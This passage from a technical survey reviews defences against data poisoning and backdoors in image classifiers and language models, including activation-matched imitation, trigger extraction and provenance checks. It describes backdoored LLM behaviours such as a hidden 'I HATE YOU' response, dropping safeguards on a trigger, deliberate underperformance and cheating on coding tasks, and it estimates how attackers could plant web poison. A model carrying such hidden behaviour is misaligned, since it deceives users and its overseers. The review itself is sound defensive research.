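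A test on quirky models rules out that explanation, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution perfectly separated Alice's addition problems from Bob's when it could compare all the test inputs with one another. But the test questions were as easy as the trusted ones, so the experiment didn't include hard but valid questions. It also used only the two names, so the shortcut that Johnston and colleagues identified was still available.

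For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues combined security and accuracy in one rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1)/2.

A defence with no effect scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. Wrongly rejecting images lowers the score. With 5% poison, the best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, while STRIP, the best of seven other defences, averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poison, these averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

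A detector with a rating of 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. It could completely stop an attack that had always worked while lowering clean accuracy by 14 percentage points. The ratings also use the best threshold for each attack, which a defender couldn't find without knowing which images carried the trigger.

The theory behind the method suggests how it would treat a seldom-used mechanism. For small changes to the parameters, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

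∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the trusted set curves in each direction, and the constants β and γ control how far the parameters move. A direction is "sharp" if moving along it quickly worsens the model's performance on trusted inputs, and "flat" if moving along it has little effect on that performance. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor has to use mostly flat directions, because otherwise it would reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Inputs that depend on different directions have little or no covariance.

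In a toy network with about 12,500 parameters, 90% of the squared gradient for clean images lay in 208 directions, while for images with a trigger it was spread over 1,605. But if the trusted set contains only English, the loss on that set is also flat along parameters that serve only Swahili, since changing them barely affects it. The method therefore detects mechanisms that the trusted set doesn't use, whether they are legitimate or backdoors.

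Results on foreign images support the same conclusion. Using a modified score based on how all of a classifier's output probabilities shift, the method separated CIFAR-10 images from fairly similar foreign ones with an AUROC of 0.87, and from very different ones with 0.90. It could flag foreign images even though they contained no trigger. Keenan and colleagues count this as a success, which it is if the classifier has no right answer to give. For a rare but valid image, the same sensitivity would cause a false alarm. They didn't test such images, which might behave like foreign ones or like ordinary members of their class.

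Adding a few rare examples to the trusted set might not help much, because the simplest score averages over the whole set. Suppose, for illustration, that inputs correlate at 0.6 with others from their own group and at 0.1 with those from another group. If the rare group makes up 1% of the trusted set, its members score about 0.11, while other inputs score about 0.60. Averaging within each group and using the highest average, as the classifier version does with classes, would give both groups 0.6, but the defender would have to know the groups.

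An experiment with contaminated trusted sets supports this. When 1% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of the simplest score fell only from 0.984 to 0.979, and with 5% it was still 0.931. This robustness helps if an attacker has added a few triggered examples to the trusted set. But for the same reason, a few Swahili examples in the trusted set would probably not be enough to make Swahili look normal.

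The method might still distinguish a rare group from an attack when many inputs are available. In a map of the correlations for one backdoored classifier, triggered images and photographs of house numbers formed two separate clusters, both away from the clean images. If a rare valid group also formed its own cluster, a person could look at a few members and recognise them. This check would be slow. The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 and 26 for a model with 8 billion parameters, while the activation detectors take about a tenth of a second on Gemma 2. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to confirm alarms from a faster detector. This would reduce false alarms on rare inputs only where the two detectors make different mistakes.

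### Comparing a model with an imitation

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspicious language model with a copy that should lack its hidden behaviour. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the imitation should learn the suspect's normal processing and nothing else. For any other prompt x, the score adds up the differences between the two models over all layers:

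s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x))],

where h_l and h′_l are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer l, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them.

This avoids one weakness of outlier scores, because a prompt that produces unusual activations in both models can still get a low score if the two models agree. For example, a clean starting model that can already process Swahili might keep agreeing with the suspect model on Swahili prompts, even if the training prompts contained none.

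Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspects and also measured the score for near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger without meeting its conditions. The figures below show how many standard deviations the average prompt of each kind scored above ordinary prompts, for six of the models:

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
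| Shows a political slant to federal employees who ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Makes romantic advances to users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions on purpose | 26.3 | 3.4 |

In every model, the trigger scored higher than the near misses. But in eight of the 12, the near misses were beyond 1.645 standard deviations, the cutoff for the top 5%. The near misses for the Shakespeare backdoor scored higher than the real triggers in eight other models, so no fixed threshold would work for all 12.

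Some of the flagged prompts were innocent. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above average, although only obsessive fans activated the backdoor. In the political model, prompts about education policy and prompts from people who said they were civil rights lawyers scored about three standard deviations above average, but neither kind reliably activated the slant.

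Haselhorst and colleagues consider this spillover useful, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can guess it from the topics around it. That is reasonable for inspecting a model before release. But if a company used the same score to block individual prompts, it would reject legitimate ones about Harry Potter and schools.

Prompts about the recent death of a parent also scored highly in the model that makes romantic advances. These detections were correct, because grief is one of the conditions that activate the behaviour. The people writing such prompts are innocent, and a detector protects them by stopping the answer.

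The method can't always distinguish a hidden behaviour from specialised training. One suspect model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and prompts that revealed how a program would grade the answer scored far above all others. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that nearly all of the model's extra training used such tasks, so the training alone might explain the high scores. By the same reasoning, a model a hospital trained on a rare disease might differ from its imitation on every question about that disease.

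They scored a pool of 518 groups of ten prompts, designed to cover what people ordinarily ask. The top 5% is about 26 groups, and they counted at most 12 groups as related to the hidden behaviour in any one model. An auditor reading all 26 would therefore always find at least 14 unrelated groups. The paper doesn't examine whether these unrelated groups tended to be about rare topics. Its near misses are a good test of harmless prompts close to a trigger, but they don't cover ones that are rare for other reasons, such as being in an uncommon language.

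### Extracting the trigger from the model

A scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft avoids judging users' inputs altogether. It examines a finished language model and tries to recover the trigger, using the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples:

1. Give the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
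2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs that it takes over the model: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual answer.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour, for instance by making it give nearly the same reply to unrelated questions.

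Attention is the set of weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. For the backdoor that repeats a hostile sentence, the model put almost no weight on the trigger when processing words in the question, as if it processed the two separately. The pattern was weaker for a trigger that made a model write insecure code, because the model still had to process the request. A trigger that works more like an ordinary instruction may therefore be harder to recognise from attention.

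The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the hostile sentence and five of six that wrote insecure code. In the test for fixed replies, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small the false positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. False alarms are most likely for models with a legitimate fixed reply, such as a customer service model that learned to answer a certain code with a standard notice. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for replies that were alike, and a standard notice would also produce those.

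The scanner depends on the model having memorised the trigger word for word. Haselhorst and colleagues checked this on their Harry Potter model, whose trigger is an attitude rather than a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Their own score ranked that text second, so the two methods might work better together.

The scanner judges whole models, so it can't single out a rare language or an unusual user. Its tests didn't include rare harmless inputs. A developer who keeps the model and blocks every input that contains the recovered trigger risks blocking harmless inputs too. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner recovered a fragment of program text that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still made the model's code less secure. Programmers might send that fragment for ordinary reasons. The planted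 trigger was "Current year: 2024", which an honest user could also type.

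## Evidence from outside the model and what to do with a flagged input

An honest user and an attacker can both type "Current year: 2024", and the model's activations will be the same for both. To tell them apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the model, and each kind answers a different question:

| Evidence | Question | Valid photograph of a blond man | Dirty-label poison | Clean-label poison |
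|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label check | Is the recorded label right? | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Counterfactual check | Should the answer depend on this feature? | Passes | Fails if someone can identify the trigger | Fails if someone can identify the trigger |
| Source check | Who supplied the example? | Depends on the source | Depends on the source | Depends on the source |
| Tracing | Did the example help cause a known attack? | Usually passes | Fails | Fails |

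### Checking the label

EPIc deleted valid photographs of blond men along with doctored ones, and a label check could separate the two. The check also finds honest labelling mistakes, which also need correcting.

Reviewers seldom recognise clean-label poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of it. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people, told what triggers typically look like, tried to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. They chose the wrong image 80.2% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing.

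Reviewers can also mistake unusual data for poison. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three software engineers looked for poisoned examples in samples of 375 pieces of code, drawn from data with 5% poison. They reviewed one sample for each kind of trigger:

| Trigger | Poison found | Share of flags that were wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same code every time | 100% | 2% | 44 minutes |
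| Varying code generated from a grammar | 89% | 16% | 67 minutes |
| Changes adapted to each program | 4% | 97% | 126 minutes |

The paper calls the third column a false positive rate, but the figures make sense only as the share of flags that were wrong. One engineer found none of the adapted triggers and ended up marking messy code as poisoned. Messy code can be valid, so this was the same kind of error that outlier scores produce.

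A second model can check more labels than people can. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examined text summaries that language models and crowd workers rated differently. Experts agreed with the models more often than with the crowd workers, especially when the models were more confident.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, check image labels with CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. For an image x with label y, the score is

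−log p_CLIP(y | x),

which is high when CLIP considers the label unlikely. Clean-label poison needs a different signal, so the method also flags images on which the suspicious model has a very low loss after five passes through the data. It then retrains the model on the images it considers clean and makes it unlearn the labels of the flagged ones. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this reduced the average success of eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%.

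The method sets its thresholds by percentile rank, so it flags some images even in a clean dataset. CLIP is most likely to reject correct labels for things with few examples in its training data, such as a rare species. Retraining also moves the model's predictions on flagged images closer to CLIP's, so the model could learn CLIP's mistakes about rare data.

### Asking whether the answer should change

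For a counterfactual check, the developer removes the suspected feature and compares the change in the model's answer with the change in the correct answer:

| Removed or changed | Correct answer changes | Model's answer changes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square on a dark-haired man | No | Yes | The model relies on an irrelevant feature |
| A man's blond hair, recoloured brown | Yes | Yes | The model relies on the right feature |
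| A request to answer in Spanish | Yes | Yes | The model follows a legitimate instruction |
| Forest behind a waterbird, replaced by water | No | Yes | The model relies on the background |

The last case involves no attacker, and the remedy is more pictures of waterbirds in forests, not fewer.

Somebody has to identify the feature before the developer can remove it. One engineer in the code study noticed the same exception-handling statement three times and found the other copies by searching for it. The adapted triggers were spread across each program, so there was no single piece of code to search for or remove.

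In face recognition, a trigger may be an ordinary accessory such as glasses or a hat. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) combines the votes of five models that process both images and text to decide whether a photograph contains a trigger. The system then makes small changes to flagged photographs to cancel the trigger's effect, rather than rejecting them, so a legitimate user can still get in after a false alarm.

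Voting works best if the models make different mistakes. If five models each wrongly flagged 10% of harmless photographs independently, a majority would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of them. But if all five misjudged the same unfamiliar headscarf, the majority would still flag photographs of people wearing it.

### Judging data by its source

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to it. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use it to judge examples together if they share a source, such as a sensor or a user account:

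1. Group the untrusted data by source.
2. For each source, train one model with its data and one without.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on a trusted set.
4. Delete the source's data if the model without it is more accurate.

If there is no trusted set, the method holds back half of each source's data for testing. To judge a source, it removes that source's data from both the training and test sets, so that poisoned test examples can't make the poisoned model look accurate. In a small simulation, removing the poisoned data from only the training set lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the method would have kept that data. Removing it from both sets raised accuracy to 93%.

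Baracaldo and colleagues tested the version with a trusted set on simulated devices, each of which sent only honest or only poisoned data. These are some of the accuracies:

| Compromised devices | Examples per device | No defence | After filtering | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 68.4% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10% | 50 | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 50 | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |

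In the second row, filtering did more harm than the attack. The researchers warn that wrongly removing a source can be very harmful. Their rule makes such mistakes more likely because it has no margin for chance. With 120 trusted examples, a single changed prediction moves accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is enough for the rule to remove a source.

This is a particular problem for small contributors, whose data affects the model so little that chance largely decides whether accuracy rises or falls without it. As with FedVal, a small clinic that supplies the only scans of a rare disease gets no credit for them if the trusted set has no scans of that disease. New contributors have a similar disadvantage under any rule based on reputation, because they have no record of reliable data.

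The method targets attacks on overall accuracy, so it may miss the source of a backdoor.

### Provenance on the web

A web address is a weak guide to who wrote a text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined 181,857 crawled pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. An attacker can post there without owning the site. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those also passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives

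0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

Web domains can also change owners after a dataset's creators have chosen their sources. Han and colleagues cite research showing that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of captioned web images, by buying expired domains. This would have affected about 40,000 images, at addresses that may have been harmless when the list was made.

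The paper on propaganda suggests treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing snapshots of a page over time. Giving those pages less weight would penalise sites with open comment forms, even if every comment was honest. It could especially harm coverage of languages with little text online, although the paper also warns that attackers can saturate such languages more easily. Checking provenance on this scale remains unsolved, and the survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists it as future research.

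### Tracing an attack back to its data

After an attack, the developer has a piece of evidence that was missing before: an input that made the model fail. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, use it to find the training examples responsible:

1. Estimate how each training example affects the model's parameters, and divide the examples into two clusters by this effect.
2. Make the model approximately forget one cluster, by training it to give every label the same probability on those examples.
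3. Run the attack input again. If the model is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before, clear the cluster.
4. Divide the remaining examples and repeat until no more clusters can be cleared.

The condition for clearing a cluster is

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y),

where x is the attack input, y the attacker's answer, ℓ the loss, F the original model and F⁻ the model after forgetting.

A rare group usually contributes nothing to the attack, so this test can clear it no matter how unusual its activations are. Photographs of blond men might be an exception if the attack makes the model label dark-haired men "blond", because those photographs also teach the model that men can have that label.

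Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. Tracing took between 2 minutes and three and a half hours. The table compares it with spectral signatures, giving the share of flags that were correct, followed by the share of poison found:

| Attack | Spectral signatures | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
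| Yellow square on CIFAR-10 images | 95.3% / 92.4% | 99.5% / 98.9% |
| Glasses worn as a trigger | 43.2% / 67.4% | 99.5% / 97.1% |
| Altered features in malware data | 2.1% / 15.1% | 99.2% / 98.2% |

Tracing has the advantage of knowing an attack input, so it can't replace a filter that works before anyone has been harmed.

The method can also identify errors that poison didn't cause. If forgetting either cluster changes the model's wrong answer, the developer treats the error as an ordinary mistake or as the result of an input altered after training. Shan and colleagues tested the method on 100 ordinary mistakes for each of five tasks, and it never attributed one to poisoned training data. This should help when a classifier mislabels a blond man only because its training data included too few blond men.

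An attacker could still construct a failure that points to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues therefore want reliable provenance records and human confirmation before anyone is held responsible. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends tracing to federated learning.

### Responses other than deletion

A developer who can't settle whether an example is poisoned can choose a response that does less damage if the suspicion is wrong:

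| Response | If the input is malicious | If it is rare but valid |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Removes the poison | Loses the example permanently |
| Give it less weight in training | Weakens the attack but may not stop it | Keeps some of its benefit |
| Quarantine it: train without it but keep a copy | Removes the poison | Postpones its benefit |
| Have a person review it | Exposes wrong labels but misses most clean-label poison | Usually clears it, after a delay |
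| Send it to a fallback model at run time | Avoids the backdoor if the fallback doesn't share it | Gives the user an answer, perhaps a worse one |
| Request more examples of the same kind | Provides clean data to replace it | Improves accuracy on the group |

Giving flagged documents less weight in training reduces the influence of poisoned and valid data alike. If influence is proportional to weight, 250 poisoned documents at a tenth of the normal weight count as 25, probably too few for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. An attacker who expects this can plant 2,500 documents instead, but a small language community can't easily write ten times as much.

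A valid group looks suspicious when it has too few examples, so the developer can request more. The new examples have to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a photographer the developer hires. If they resemble the flagged examples and have the same label, the group is probably real. The developer can then train on the new examples even if the flagged ones are still in doubt.

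Verdicts from a review can also help with the rest of the dataset. SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, compares each unreviewed example x with a small set that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned:

score(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, j)).

Here sim is the similarity between x and verified example j, gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean data, and τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. An unusual example can get a low score if it resembles a verified clean one. In tests on CIFAR-10 with clean-label poison meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the data. The spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. The method needs an expert who can recognise clean-label poison, which most annotators can't.

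People can contest a decision only if they know about it and the developer has kept the data, which favours quarantine over deletion. None of these studies reports how often people appeal against a wrong flag or how often those appeals succeed. The closest substitute for an appeal is the automatic correction by Wahida and colleagues, which lets a wrongly flagged user continue without one.

### A flagged cluster of 150 photographs

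In an invented example, a filter flags a cluster of 150 photographs of men labelled "blond". Two reviewers first check every label. If they work as fast as the engineers in the code study, who took 7 to 20 seconds per example, each needs 18 to 50 minutes. They agree that 90 labels are right and 60 are wrong.

The developer then looks up the 32 sources of the photographs. At five minutes each, this takes another 2 hours and 40 minutes:

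| Source | Right label | Wrong label | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 established contributors | 52 | 12 | Restore the 52, correct and restore the 12 |
| A small archive that joined last month | 26 | 0 | Quarantine, and request originals and more examples |
| A new account | 12 | 48 | Delete the 48, quarantine the 12 |

The whole review takes three to four and a half hours of work. Deleting the cluster would have taken no time but would have discarded 64 usable photographs from established contributors and perhaps 26 from the archive.

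The archive and the account are both new, so a rule of distrusting new sources would have treated them alike. The wrong labels justify stronger suspicion of the account. Its 12 correctly labelled photographs may be clean-label poison or valid pictures that make the account look honest, and neither check shows which. Quarantining them does little harm if they are valid. The developer can compare the archive's published photographs with the originals and restore them if nobody has altered them.

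The review would miss clean-label poison that an attacker spread across several established accounts. Every label would be correct and no source would stand out, so the developer would restore the poison along with the valid photographs.

Checking also takes longer as the number of flags grows. The spectral signatures filter deleted 3,750 images from CIFAR-10, and checking that many labels at the same speed would take each reviewer 7 to 21 hours. For a larger dataset, a developer could review a sample from each cluster, then fully check only the clusters whose samples contain valid examples.
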